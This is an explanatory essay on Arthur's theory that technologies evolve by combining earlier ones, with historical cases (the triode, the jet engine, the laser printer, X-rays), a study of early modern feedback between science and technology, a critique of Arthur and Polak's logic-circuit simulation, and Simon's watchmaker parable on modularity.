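# How new technologies are built from existing ones, and whether AI builds itself this way

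## What the combinatorial account says and where it came from

Combinatorial evolution is the process in which new technologies are built from earlier ones and then become parts of later ones. The name comes from W. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, who set out the idea most fully in his book *The Nature of Technology* (2009). Others had the idea long before him, including the engineer Robert Thurston, who published a version of it in 1889. Economists have since built growth models on the idea, and it bears on whether AI capability accumulates on its own.

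Arthur's favourite example is radio. In the early 1900s the American inventor Lee de Forest, looking for a better way to detect radio signals, added a third electrode to a two-electrode vacuum tube. He hoped the new tube, the triode, would amplify the weak signals of the day, but it did not do so by itself. In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an excerpt from his 2009 book, Arthur describes how several engineers, including de Forest, combined the triode with existing circuit parts in 1911 and 1912 to make a working amplifier.

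Arthur had earlier traced the rest of the chain with the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak, in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004). The amplifier made possible the oscillator, a circuit that generates a pure wave of a single frequency. (It does so by feeding part of an amplifier's output back to its input.) With an oscillator to hand, engineers could build a heterodyne mixer, which shifts a signal from one frequency to another. The mixer depends on a fact about waves. Multiply two sine waves of frequencies f₁ and f₂, and the product contains their difference and their sum:

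sin(2πf₁t) · sin(2πf₂t) = ½ cos(2π(f₁ − f₂)t) − ½ cos(2π(f₁ + f₂)t)

Mixing a station's signal at 1,000 kilohertz with a locally generated wave at 1,455 kilohertz produces, among other frequencies, a signal at 455 kilohertz. A receiver can convert every station's signal to 455 kilohertz this way, so the rest of its circuits need to work well only at that frequency. Engineers combined oscillators and mixers with other standard parts to build continuous-wave transmitters and receivers, which made broadcasting possible.

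Engineers could also use the triode as a relay, because a small voltage on its grid can switch a current on or off, with "off" for 0 and "on" for 1. They wired relays together to make logic circuits, which they used to build the early computers. De Forest had added his electrode only to detect radio signals better, but within about four decades the triode had led to both modern radio and electronic computing.

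### Three claims

Arthur's account comes down to this:

1. Technologies consist of other technologies.
2. Every technology puts some natural effect to use.
3. Each new technology can become a part of later ones.

*The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) defines a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose. This definition covers methods and processes as well as devices, so a diesel engine, a speech recognition algorithm and the Haber process for making ammonia are all technologies. A component is a part of a technology. It has its own purpose, so it is also a technology, and most components have components of their own. Recombination means putting known components or ideas together in a new way.

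Penicillin looks like a counterexample to the first claim. It is a means to a purpose, but nobody assembled it from earlier devices; Alexander Fleming noticed what a mould did to bacteria. Arthur replies that a usable drug required processes to isolate the active substance, purify it, and produce and deliver it in quantity, and that a society without those processes could not have had penicillin. That is true, but it changes the claim from "a technology consists of earlier technologies" to "earlier technologies made it possible". The second version is much easier to satisfy, since it counts the technologies used to make something as well as the ones it contains. Arthur accepts the looser wording and admits that which of the many contributing techniques count as parents is to some degree a matter of taste. The claim is hard to refute in this form, and for the same reason it excludes less than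 the radio story might suggest.

The second claim addresses what recombination alone cannot explain. No rearrangement of flint and obsidian produces a magnetic resonance scanner. In *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009), the text of a talk, Arthur says that phenomena must also come in from outside the existing stock. A phenomenon is a natural effect that a technology puts to use, such as the response of certain atomic nuclei to magnetic fields or the reflection of radio waves from metal. Arthur calls the idea of using that reflection to find aircraft a principle. People reach new phenomena with instruments they already have, so this step also depends on older technologies. The account therefore has two sources of novelty, recombination and the capture of new effects.

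Arthur qualifies the third claim. He says most new technologies serve their own purpose and never become building blocks, while a few, like the triode, become parts of many others. Components also tend to come in families, called domains, such as digital electronics. Engineers learn and use the components of a domain together, along with the practices and knowledge that go with them.

### What Arthur kept of Darwin

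The novelist Samuel Butler was calling for an evolutionary theory of technology barely four years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared. In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, Arthur says that attempts at such a theory usually borrow Darwin's mechanism directly. In these theories, many designers try slightly different versions of a device, the better versions survive, later designers copy them, and small differences add up to something new.

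Arthur thinks this works for devices that already exist, and helicopters and mobile phones do improve this way. But a jet engine is not a piston engine with a long series of changes. Instead of turning a propeller, it drives a stream of gas backward and takes its thrust from the reaction. There is no intermediate engine that is slightly better than a piston engine and slightly worse than a jet. Arthur argues that the computer did not grow out of accumulated changes to electromechanical calculators either, nor radar out of random variation in the radio circuits of the 1930s. In each case engineers took components from elsewhere and organized them around a different principle.

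Descent is the part of Darwin's theory that the combinatorial account keeps. In lecture slides, *Technology and Combinatorial Evolution* (2016), Arthur separates two meanings of evolution, that lineages change form over time and that all organisms share common ancestors. The jet engine has ancestors in the second sense, since compressors and gas turbines came before it, but it did not branch off from a single parent. Gradual variation and selection begin once the device exists and engineers start refining it. Combination also occurs in biology, where bacteria share genes and the complex cell seems to have begun as a union of simpler ones. Arthur regards such events as rare in biology but as the normal source of novelty in technology.

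Part of this conclusion follows from a definition. Arthur counts a device as radically new only if it achieves its purpose by a principle new to that purpose. By that test, James Watt's steam engine, which added a separate condenser to Thomas Newcomen's, is an improvement rather than an invention, however much it mattered to industry. A jump requires a change of principle, so changes that keep the same principle can never add up to one. How often important devices arrive by such jumps is a historical question, and some of Arthur's own cases are less clear than the jet engine. The cavity magnetron, the tube that generated microwaves for wartime radar, is usually credited to John Randall and Harry Boot. But it followed a decade of work on split-anode magnetrons, and Hans Hollmann had a US patent on a cavity magnetron two years earlier. Arthur grants that many so-called inventions are improvements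 on earlier versions of a known idea. His objection to pure gradualism stands, but the line between a new device and a refined one is much less clear in the historical record than in his definition.

### Earlier versions of the idea

In 1911, the economist Joseph Schumpeter made combination central to his theory of economic change. He wrote in *The Theory of Economic Development* that to produce is to combine materials and forces, and that development consists in carrying out "new combinations". He meant only combinations that no series of small adjustments could reach. His example was that adding any number of mail coaches never produces a railway, which is the same argument as the one about the jet engine.

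Schumpeter's combinations were broader than Arthur's. He listed five: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply and a new organization of an industry. Several of these need no new device. They also compete for resources, because the labour and materials for a new combination usually have to come out of an old one, whereas an engineer can design a triode into a computer without taking the idea of the triode away from radio. Schumpeter saw that each development creates the conditions for the next, which is the starting point of Arthur's third claim. But he deliberately left this out of his theory, because he thought a theory of development should not take earlier development as given.

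Two American sociologists, William Ogburn and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan, took up the idea and wanted to replace the history of great inventors with a history of accumulating culture. Their best evidence was simultaneous invention. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010), a study of Ogburn's work, describes a list he published with Dorothy Thomas in 1922 of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Ogburn thought some other mathematician would have found the calculus if neither Newton nor Leibniz had lived. Some entries are less convincing than others. The three inventors of the laryngoscope, for example, are spread over twenty-six years, so the later ones could have heard of the earlier work. Still, a list of that length is hard to reconcile with the view that inventions depend mainly on rare individuals, and it is what one would expect if the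 necessary parts had become available to many people at about the same time.

Ogburn also proposed a reason why invention might speed up. He argued that a larger stock of material culture leads to more inventions because people have more to invent with. Nobody could have built a streetcar from the materials and techniques of the last ice age. He compared the process to compound interest but listed ways the comparison fails. Societies lose some inventions, and inventions differ in how many others they lead to, whereas units of money are all alike. Steam power led to many further inventions, and the turbine to far fewer. Growth should therefore come in jumps rather than at a constant rate.

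Abbott Payson Usher, an economic historian who published a history of mechanical inventions in 1929, tried to explain what happens in the inventor's mind. He drew on Wolfgang Köhler's experiments, in which chimpanzees learned to reach distant fruit with a nearby stick. In Arthur's summary, Usher divided invention into four steps: someone perceives a problem, circumstances bring together what its solution requires, an act of insight follows, and a long period of critical revision comes last. Arthur finds this frustratingly vague, since the second step comes down to luck or trial and error. Arthur's own account is more definite about the structure of the problem. An inventor looks for a principle that will serve the need, meets sub-problems in making it work, and works down through them until each can be solved with means already available. But Arthur still attributes the association of a need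 with a principle to the subconscious, and calls it a mystery.

Economists returned to combination in the 1990s. Paul Romer likened ideas to recipes and stressed how many recipes a modest set of ingredients allows. (A hundred ingredients, each either in or out, give about 10³⁰ mixtures.) Martin Weitzman put the pairing of old ideas into a formal model of growth. The biologist Stuart Kauffman had been developing the idea of the adjacent possible: everything that could be made in one step from what exists now. In 1912, it included the oscillator but not the smartphone. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) uses the idea in a mathematical model of cumulative invention, in the same line of work as the TAP (theory of the adjacent possible) equation. Since 1987, Arthur had been discussing with Kauffman how technologies create technologies, so the two bodies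 of work developed in parallel.

Little in the central idea of Arthur's book was new when it appeared. He said in the 2009 talk that earlier writers had mostly given the idea only a few sentences or a paragraph. That understates the work of Ogburn, who wrote about invention for more than thirty years. Arthur's own contribution was to combine an account of what a technology is made of with a separate place for natural effects and a mechanism linking the two.

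### Three meanings of "builds itself"

Arthur and Polak write that technology "builds itself out of itself". This can mean that past inventions widen what people can make next, that invention speeds up as inventions accumulate, or that the process runs without human choice. The evidence for these three claims differs in kind and strength.

The wider claim has a good deal of support, both from histories like that of the triode and from statistical studies. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014) uses the technology codes that the US patent office assigns to patents, and finds that novelty comes mostly from combining codes and seldom from new codes. The method can only use what the codes record, so it detects combination better than anything else. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) derives a formula for how much building on earlier technologies helps or hinders making new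 ones, tests it on historical data from three domains, and also concludes that technologies come from combinations of existing ones.

Ogburn expected inventions to accumulate roughly exponentially because, as the encyclopaedic entry *William Fielding Ogburn* explains, the number of possible combinations increases with the size of the stock. But the pace of invention doesn't necessarily rise as a result, because somebody has to find the useful combinations, and *The mathematical structure of innovation* points out that a larger stock also leaves more candidates to sift through. Deciding which effect is stronger requires a measure of invention over time. Ogburn recognised that this is hard to get because records are fuller for recent years, so a simple count would show acceleration even if there had been none.

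Arthur and Polak say that technology creates itself provided that one sets aside the human activities that create it, so Arthur is not claiming that technology can do without human choice. In the book he compares technology to a coral reef, which builds itself through the activity of small organisms. Setting the organisms aside is a reasonable way to study the reef's shape, but it cannot show that the reef would grow without them. Ogburn also had to address human choice, because critics called him a technological determinist. According to Godin, by the 1940s he was answering that inevitability and choice lie on a continuum of probabilities, and that people keep a relative freedom to choose.

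## Technologies as assemblies that put natural effects to use

A jet engine is a good test of Arthur's claims that technologies consist of other technologies and that every technology puts some natural effect to use. The engine's purpose is to push an aircraft forward. Air enters at the front, a compressor squeezes it, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas spins a turbine on its way out. The turbine drives the compressor, and the escaping gas pushes the engine forward by reaction.

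Each of these parts has its own job and its own parts. Arthur (2008), in *Technologies and Improvement*, traces the compressor's parts down to the assembly that controls its guide vanes, movable blades that direct incoming air. A pressure sensor is one level below that assembly.

| Part | What it is for | Some of its own parts |
|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | Push an aircraft forward | Intake, compressor, combustion system, turbine, exhaust |
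| Compressor system | Raise the pressure of the air before the fuel burns | Compressor stages, guide-vane system, bleed valves |
| Guide-vane system | Regulate the air entering the compressor | Vanes, control assembly |
| Control assembly | Sense outside conditions and adjust the vanes | Sensors, actuators |
| Pressure sensor | Turn a change in air pressure into movement | A sealed metal capsule |

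A simple pressure capsule swells when the pressure outside it drops. It contains no smaller devices and relies on a natural property of thin metal, which bends under pressure and springs back.

Arthur calls this pattern recursion. Each part is also a technology, with its own purpose and effect, down to parts that have no components. Arthur says the hierarchy can be five or six layers deep. Parts on different branches depend on each other, as the compressor and the turbine do, so the hierarchy isn't a strict tree. Every level also uses natural effects. The whole engine relies on reaction, the compressor on air gaining pressure as it slows down, and the capsule on the springiness of metal.

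In *An -ology of technology*, a 2010 review of Arthur's book in Issues in Science and Technology, Dan Gordon objects that recursion adds little to the argument. The objection is fair for finished machines, but recursion matters more for how people invent, because someone with the right idea for a whole engine can still fail to get one of its valves to work.

### From a need to a working device

In Arthur's account, a technology's principle is the idea of using a natural effect for some purpose. Air pressure, for example, falls with altitude whether or not anyone makes use of it, and the idea of using that fall to measure an aircraft's height is a principle. Much of the work comes afterwards, in solving the sub-problems that the principle raises.

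The jet engine began with the need for an engine that worked well at high altitude. In the 1920s designers knew that aircraft could fly faster in the thin air there, but piston engines had trouble drawing in enough oxygen and propellers had less air to push against. The British engineer Frank Whittle wanted a power unit that was light and efficient, could cope with thin air and, if possible, needed no propeller. In 1929 he considered rockets, a rotating nozzle, a turbine driving a propeller, and a ducted fan driven by a piston engine, all borrowed from machines with other uses. He then thought of keeping the fan and its jet but replacing the piston engine with a turbine.

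That principle created sub-problems. The compressor had to raise the pressure more than existing compressors did, and in early tests the combustion chambers overheated and clogged with soot. Whittle dealt with these problems by pushing ordinary engineering further. When ordinary engineering isn't enough, a sub-problem needs its own invention, based on a new principle that creates further sub-problems.

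Gary Starkweather faced several kinds of sub-problem when he built the laser printer at Xerox in the early 1970s. His principle was to draw the page with a laser on the drum of a copier. To print a page in a few seconds, he had to switch the beam on and off 50 million times a second, so he developed a very fast shutter. Engineers suspected that intense light would wear out the drum's coating, but his tests showed that it did not. The laser was too heavy to swing, so he kept it still and bounced the beam off a spinning mirror with many facets. This created a new problem, because the facets had to line up to within 6 arc-seconds, or one six-hundredth of a degree, and machining them that precisely cost too much. He solved this by adding a lens that corrected for slightly misaligned facets.

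Sub-problems can take far more work than the original idea. By the late 1930s many physicists knew that a nuclear chain reaction could release enormous energy. But a bomb needed uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. One way to separate it was to pump uranium gas through porous barriers, since lighter molecules pass through slightly faster. Even under ideal conditions, one pass multiplied the ratio of uranium-235 to the heavier uranium-238 by only 1.0043. To go from 0.7 per cent to, say, 90 per cent, engineers had to raise that ratio from about 0.007 to 9, so the number of passes n had to satisfy

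1.0043ⁿ ≥ 9 / 0.007

which gives about 1,700 passes. The gas also corroded the seals in the pumps, and engineers had to develop new ones from Teflon, then a new material.

In Arthur's scheme, the hard part of an invention can lie in the principle or several levels below it, which explains why one invention looks like a flash of insight and another like a national construction programme. But all these projects succeeded, and a failed project would also have a principle and sub-problems, one of them unsolved. The scheme therefore describes how inventors work but doesn't predict which of them will succeed. Arthur also excludes from it the random combinations that chemists and biologists make and test, and legal and trading customs that nobody designed.

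### Structural deepening

Whittle's first engine had few of the inner layers in the table. Arthur (1993), in *Why Do Things Become More Complex?*, describes a prototype with a few hundred parts and only one moving part, the joined compressor and turbine. By the 1990s jet engines had more than 22,000 parts and were 30 to 50 times as powerful.

Engineers improve a design partly by swapping in better parts, such as combustion chambers made of better materials. They also add subsystems that get around a limit, which Arthur calls structural deepening. In jet engines, hotter combustion gave more power but melted the turbine blades, so engineers circulated cooling air inside the blades. To get higher pressure, they put many compressors in a row. The row had to work at different speeds and altitudes, so they added guide vanes and then a control assembly to set them. High-pressure air could surge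 backward through the compressors, so they added bleed valves to release it, and these needed sensors and controls too.

The instrument that the astronomers Geoff Marcy and Paul Butler used to find planets around other stars also grew more complicated as they fixed its problems. A planet makes its star wobble, which slightly shifts the frequency of the star's light. Saturn, for example, moves the Sun at about 3 metres per second. Marcy and Butler passed the starlight through iodine vapour, which marks it with a fixed reference pattern. The iodine chamber drifted in temperature, so they added a stabilizer. The Earth's own motion distorted the readings, so they added correction software. With fixes like these, the precision improved from about 50 metres per second in 1990 to about 1 metre per second by 2008. INGENIO's *Stanford Seminar on Science, Technology and Society* (2011) includes a medical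 example, the artificial spinal disc, which also grew more complicated because its original concept was crude.

Arthur expects such additions to bring smaller and smaller gains until someone finds a simpler principle and the cycle starts again. The jet engine, for example, replaced a piston engine that had become very complicated by the 1930s. But he offers no way to tell when the change will come, and airliners still fly on gas turbines some ninety years after Whittle's prototype. A rising part count also doesn't prove that the parts are useful. Arthur gives the counterexample of university administration, where offices can become entrenched because their staff have careers to protect.

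### How new effects enter

Swapping parts and adding subsystems mostly rely on known effects, but people can also use existing instruments to discover new effects, which then make new instruments possible. In 1895 the physicist Wilhelm Röntgen was experimenting with a glass tube that carried an electric discharge through a near-vacuum, which required two existing technologies, a vacuum pump and a source of high voltage. He found by accident that the tube was giving off X-rays, which passed through solid matter. Within two months he had circulated pictures of the bones in his wife's hand, which made the medical use obvious. Physicists later found that crystals scatter X-rays in regular patterns, and they built instruments that use those patterns to work out the arrangement of atoms.

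The apparatus used to discover X-rays was a combination of existing parts, such as pumps and coils, but the fact that bone absorbs more X-rays than flesh does not depend on how those parts were arranged. The combinatorial account can explain why nobody discovered X-rays in 1695, but it can't explain what the tube would reveal. Calling the discovery a combination just because it used an apparatus would make almost anything people do a combination.

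Being able to see an effect isn't enough to put it to use either. John Tyndall in 1876 and André Gratia in the 1920s both noticed the effect behind penicillin before Fleming did in 1928, but only Fleming proposed a use and began systematic experiments. It still took another 13 years to produce usable penicillin.

People also tend to discover natural effects in clusters. As physicists came to understand electricity between 1800 and 1875, they found induction, the deflection of charges by magnetic fields, electromagnetic radiation and more. The generator, the motor, the telephone and eventually radio followed. These discoveries matter for the pace of invention because new parts increase the number of possible combinations but not the number of natural effects. More parts help people find effects only to the extent that they provide better instruments.

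### Feedback between science and technology

If technologies reveal effects and effects make new technologies possible, science and technology should be able to speed each other up. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued in 2002 that modern economic growth began this way. He distinguishes propositional knowledge, about how nature works, from prescriptive knowledge, about how to do things. He argued that the feedback between them was absent or negative for most of history and became positive in the eighteenth century. According to ASA Culture Section's *Culture, Useful Knowledge, and A Belief in Human Agency* (2020), this positive feedback is why the British "wave of gadgets" of 1760 to 1800 led to further waves, whereas earlier bursts of invention had died out.

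*Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2025) gives waterwheels as an example of theory and practice improving each other. Mathematicians such as Leonhard Euler tried to improve the wheels with theory, and their first predictions were usually wrong. But their work left definite questions that engineers such as John Smeaton could test with models and measurements, and the results improved the theory. Traditional wheels were about 30 to 40 per cent efficient, and the improved designs reached 60 to 80 per cent. Bad science could also mislead engineers, and poor instruments could mislead scientists. Early telescopes made stars look like small discs, and some astronomers thought the discs were real and used them to argue against the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun.

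To see whether such cases were typical, Koschnick turned to the titles of all 285,985 works in a catalogue of English printing from 1600 to 1800. Titles at the time averaged about 55 words and served as short abstracts. He classed 6,266 of them as propositional (physics, astronomy, mathematics, chemistry and encyclopaedias) and 4,784 as prescriptive (technical works, navigation, scientific instruments and patents). A language model trained on historical English converted each title into a vector, so that he could measure how close any two titles are in meaning. He then calculated two ratios for each title:

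innovation = similarity to its field's next 20 years ÷ similarity to its field's past

received spillover = similarity to the other side's last 20 years ÷ similarity of its closest predecessors to those same works

A navigation manual scores high on innovation if later works on navigation resemble it more than earlier ones do. It scores high on spillover if it resembles recent science more than earlier, similar manuals did. For each twenty-year period, Koschnick estimated whether titles with higher spillover scores were also more innovative, controlling for field, year and length.

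| Period | Science to practical works | Practical works to science | Science to patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1640–1719 | Negative | Neutral | No estimate |
| 1720–1739 | Turning | Neutral | Neutral |
| 1740–1759 | Positive | Positive | Neutral |
| 1760–1779 | Positive | Positive | Positive |

In the last period, practical works with twice the spillover from science had innovation scores 10.6 per cent higher. The difference was 9.4 per cent for patents, and 8.3 per cent for spillover in the other direction, from practical works to science. Some of the early works that drew on science proposed ideas that could never have been profitable, such as melting metal with a burning glass. Koschnick repeated the calculation with each of the catalogue's 44 other subjects as the source of the spillover, and for 1760–1779 none had as strong a link with innovation as science did.

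The timing fits Mokyr's account, but the measures are weak. For patents from 1720 to 1799, the innovation score's correlation with historical citations is only 0.02, compared with 0.25 for modern patents. If practical books in general moved towards scientific subjects after 1740, titles close to science would score higher because they would resemble their field's future more than its past, even if science had made nobody more inventive. Koschnick had a language model rewrite every title in a plainer style and got similar results, so a change of style is unlikely to explain them, but a change of subject still could. The estimates also stop at 1779 and leave out medicine and the life sciences. Koschnick found no significant effect for textile patents, although textiles were a leading industry of the Industrial Revolution.

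These results are associations. In the December 2025 version, Koschnick also reported a causal test based on John Harris's *Lexicon technicum* of 1704, an encyclopaedia that made Newtonian science easier to look up but contained little about the trades. He found that spillovers from its science increased innovation in practical subjects over the next twenty years. A later revision omits this test from its main text. Two positive links are also not enough for self-sustaining growth, which depends on how much further science an advance in science produces through its effects on technology. Koschnick did not measure this.

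He did look at who carried ideas from science into practical work. Between 1740 and 1779, practical authors who were fellows of the Royal Society scored about 9 per cent higher than others on spillovers from science. Members of the Society of Arts, which promoted useful knowledge, scored about 13 per cent higher, while engineers did no better than other authors. Arthur makes a similar point about Cambridge's Cavendish Laboratory, which led atomic physics in the early twentieth century. The people there collectively knew almost every technique in the field, and Arthur argues that such craft takes decades to build up and spreads slowly elsewhere.

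## A computer experiment that grew logic circuits from one gate

Nobody can rerun the history of radio without the triode to see whether broadcasting still develops. Arthur and Polak built a simulation where they could run this kind of test. Its technologies are logic circuits, which turn one set of 0s and 1s into another. Logic circuits are convenient because a computer can work out exactly what each one does, and wiring two together makes another one.

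### How the simulation works

Each run starts with one part, a NAND gate (short for "not and"). It has two inputs and one output, and the output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Engineers can build every logic circuit from NAND gates alone. If the same signal goes into both inputs, the output is the opposite of that signal, so one gate can serve as NOT. Sending the output of a NAND gate through a NOT gives AND, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1:

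| x | y | x NAND y | NOT (x NAND y), or x AND y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A truth table gives the right output for every possible input. Arthur and Polak wrote a list of needs in this form, covering 87 functions that range from NOT to the addition of two 8-bit numbers (binary numbers with eight digits). At each step, the program does the following:

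1. It picks between 2 and 12 of its existing circuits at random and wires them together at random, without loops.
2. It compares the result with the list of needs.
3. It keeps the new circuit if it comes closer to a need than any existing circuit does, or if it does the same job as an existing circuit at a lower cost, which depends on the number of parts.
4. It puts the new circuit in place of the one it beat, including inside larger circuits, and can use it as a single part from then on.

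Addition shows why it helps to treat a finished circuit as a single part. To add two binary digits, a circuit needs an AND for the carry and an XOR for the sum. (XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one input is 1.) In longer numbers, every column after the first may also receive a carry, so it needs a circuit that adds three digits, called a full adder. Eight full adders in a chain, each passing its carry to the next, make an 8-bit adder. A standard full adder uses nine NAND gates, so the chain uses 72. The program can't wire that many gates together in one step, but it can wire together eight full adders when each counts as a single part.

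The program also keeps circuits that are only partly right. In one run it kept a circuit that got two of the three digits of a 2-bit sum right, and later added parts that corrected the third.

### What the program built

| Needs on the list | Result |
|---|---|
| The full list | A 4-bit adder and 8-input AND, OR and XOR within 250,000 steps, though not all in the same run |
| Broad lists, in some slower runs | No 4-bit adder until after 675,000 steps |
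| 13 needs chosen for building adders | An 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps |
| The same needs without the full adder | Not even a 2-bit adder in a million steps |

Arthur and Polak picked the 13 needs because they considered them useful for building adders. They could also hold back the harder needs until the program had met the simpler ones. Much of the speed therefore came from their knowledge of how to build an adder. In *The Nature of Technology*, Arthur reports that several runs produced an 8-bit adder but doesn't mention the shorter list of needs, which makes the program look more self-sufficient than it was.

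Blind search would still have had no chance. A circuit with n inputs can receive 2ⁿ different inputs, and for each of them its m outputs can take 2ᵐ different values. An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, so the number of possible functions of that size is

(2⁹)^65,536 = 2^589,824 > 10^177,554

Only one of these functions is 8-bit addition. The figure exaggerates the difficulty, because random wiring produces simple functions far more often than complicated ones. But there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to wire 72 NAND gates to 16 inputs, and the program can try only a tiny fraction of them in a run of 250,000 steps. *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition* (Potter, 2026) describes the program's method as a way of simplifying a search. The program combines a few working parts at a time, so it avoids most unpromising arrangements.

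Progress came in bursts. Once a run had found OR, for example, versions with three, four and five inputs soon followed. The order of discovery also mattered. In some runs the program found implication (which gives 0 only when the first input is 1 and the second is 0) before NOT, although NOT is simpler. In one such run the program built many circuits from implication, then used implication less as NOT and other simpler parts became available. Arthur compares this to a society that discovers bronze before iron and makes its tools from bronze.

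### Taking away a stepping stone

The most informative result is in the last row of the table, where the list of needs left out the full adder but still included OR and the 1-bit adder, which adds two digits. Two 1-bit adders and an OR are enough to make a full adder, but the program would have discarded one unless it came closer to meeting one of the remaining needs, such as a longer adder.

When the full adder was on the list of goals, the program sometimes found the 2-bit adder first, so it didn't always need the finished full adder. Having the full adder as a goal still helped, because the program then kept unfinished circuits that were useful for both adders. Arthur and Polak don't say how many runs they made without that goal, so it is hard to know how reliable the result is.

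They liken it to an experiment on biological evolution with much larger numbers. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) bred short computer programs that copied themselves with random errors and competed for processing time. The programs' only logic instruction was NAND, and a program got more processing time for performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, gives 1 when its two inputs match and takes at least five NAND operations.

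EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions were rewarded, but in none of 50 when only EQU was rewarded, even though the second group went through more different programs on average. In the first successful program that Lenski and colleagues analysed closely, EQU depended on 35 instructions, 22 of which were also needed for simpler functions.

Lenski and colleagues then removed the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions at a time, trying all 36 possibilities with ten populations each. EQU evolved at least once in every case, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall. No particular simpler function was essential, whereas Arthur and Polak's program made no progress on longer adders once they removed the full adder. A likely reason is that longer adders repeat the full adder, while EQU can be built in many ways. Both experiments support the need for intermediate goals,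 but only Arthur and Polak's suggests that a single missing goal can block everything beyond it.

In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a mutation that had made the program worse one step earlier. Arthur and Polak's system can't build on a harmful change in this way, because it discards any new circuit that doesn't improve on anything.

### Waves of obsolescence

New circuits can also make old ones useless. Suppose the program uses circuit A only as a part of circuit B, and then finds a better version of B that doesn't contain A. If A meets no need of its own, it drops out of use, and so do any of its parts that have no other use. Arthur and Polak compare this to the decline of horse transport, which made carriage making and much blacksmithing obsolete. Schumpeter called such episodes "gales of destruction".

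Averaged over 20 runs, the sizes of these waves roughly followed a power law, meaning that the number of waves of size s was proportional to s⁻ᵃ for some constant a. Large waves were rarer than small ones, as with earthquakes and slides in sandpiles, which follow a similar pattern. Arthur and Polak took this as a sign of self-organized criticality, a state that a system reaches by itself and in which a small disturbance can have effects of almost any size. But their network was small, so the waves covered only a short range of sizes, over which several other distributions look much like a power law. They call the pattern "suggestive" when they present it, which fits the data better than "a strong indication", the phrase they use in their conclusion.

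The program also built many circuits from a few of its parts and few or none from the rest. This matches what Arthur says about real technologies such as the triode. Some of this unevenness may come from the program's rules, though. Half of its random picks came from a group containing only the starting gate and the circuits that met a need exactly, which gave those circuits a better chance of being chosen.

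### A rerun with more searchers

For *Investigation Into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape Through Evolutionary Logical Circuits* (2020), Suyama and Sato got the original program from Polak and ran a modified version with 16 needs, including adders for one to eight digits. They compared a single searcher with groups of two, four and eight that shared the circuits they found. Each run stopped when it had met every need or after 100,000 trials.

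| Searchers | Runs that met all 16 needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 20 |
| 2 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 | 11 of 19 |
| 8 | 20 of 20 |

Every searcher built a circuit in every trial, so larger groups made far more attempts. The fastest run with eight searchers took 37,000 trials, or 296,000 attempts, nearly three times as many as a single searcher could make. The differences in the table therefore reflect the number of attempts more than any advantage of working in a group. With the same number of attempts, a single searcher would have made more inventions than a larger group did. Suyama and Sato suggest that the early stages are a bottleneck, because extra searchers can't build on simple circuits that nobody has found yet.

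Suyama and Sato's runs also produced bursts of invention followed by long plateaus, which they attribute to the program running out of uses for each new part. But their results with one searcher raise a doubt about Arthur and Polak's 8-bit adder, which appeared within 64,000 steps. Suyama and Sato's list was similar to the 13 needs, yet none of their 20 single-searcher runs had met every need on it by step 100,000. Arthur and Polak may have had a lucky run, or their result may have depended on holding back the harder needs.

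### How far the simulation resembles real invention

Testing in the simulation is exact and takes very little effort. The program only has to compare a circuit with a truth table, whereas Whittle had to build and run combustion chambers to learn that they would clog with soot. Arthur and Polak say that the closest match to their random wiring is combinatorial chemistry, the kind of random testing that Arthur leaves out of his account of how inventors work. The simulation therefore shows what a growing stock of parts makes possible, but it doesn't model how an engineer chooses among them.

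The needs are also fixed from the start, while in real economies new technologies create new needs. Arthur and Polak would have preferred simulated users whose own activities created the needs, but they used a list for simplicity. The model in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2025) includes both a society's technologies and its needs, problems and goals.

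The order of the needs matters even more. When Arthur and Polak used random truth tables as the complicated needs, the program often failed to meet them. It also did worse when they kept the complicated needs but replaced the simpler ones leading up to them with random truth tables of the same size. Adders suit the method because a long adder repeats the pattern of a short one, while a random truth table has no such pattern. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that almost all logic functions with many inputs require enormous circuits. So combination can reach complicated goals when simpler goals lead up to them, but the simulation can't show how often real needs are arranged that way.

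The simulation also includes nothing like the discovery of X-rays. NAND gates can already produce every logic function, so the program never needs a new natural effect. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) praises the simulation for representing artifacts more richly than other models, but objects that it leaves out improvements in performance and the exchange between science and technology. The first objection is a little harsh, since the program does replace circuits with ones that use fewer components. The second is correct, so the simulation tests Arthur's claims about parts but not his claim that every technology uses a natural effect.

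## How modules and standard interfaces make combining easier

In Arthur and Polak's simulation, any circuit can connect to any other because every wire carries a 0 or a 1. Most real components don't fit together so easily. Engineers avoid much of this trouble by agreeing in advance how two components will connect. This agreement is called an interface, and a component they can change or replace without redesigning the rest is called a module. A light bulb is a module because its socket and voltage are fixed, so manufacturers could replace the filament with light-emitting diodes without anyone having to rewire a house.

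### Simon's two watchmakers

The best-known argument for building in modules is a parable by Herbert Simon in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts and often have to stop to answer the phone. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart when he puts it down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger subassembly and ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

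Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus then completes a watch with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about once in 23,000 attempts. The average number of parts that a watchmaker has to add to finish an assembly of n parts, counting the ones lost to interruptions, is

(0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01

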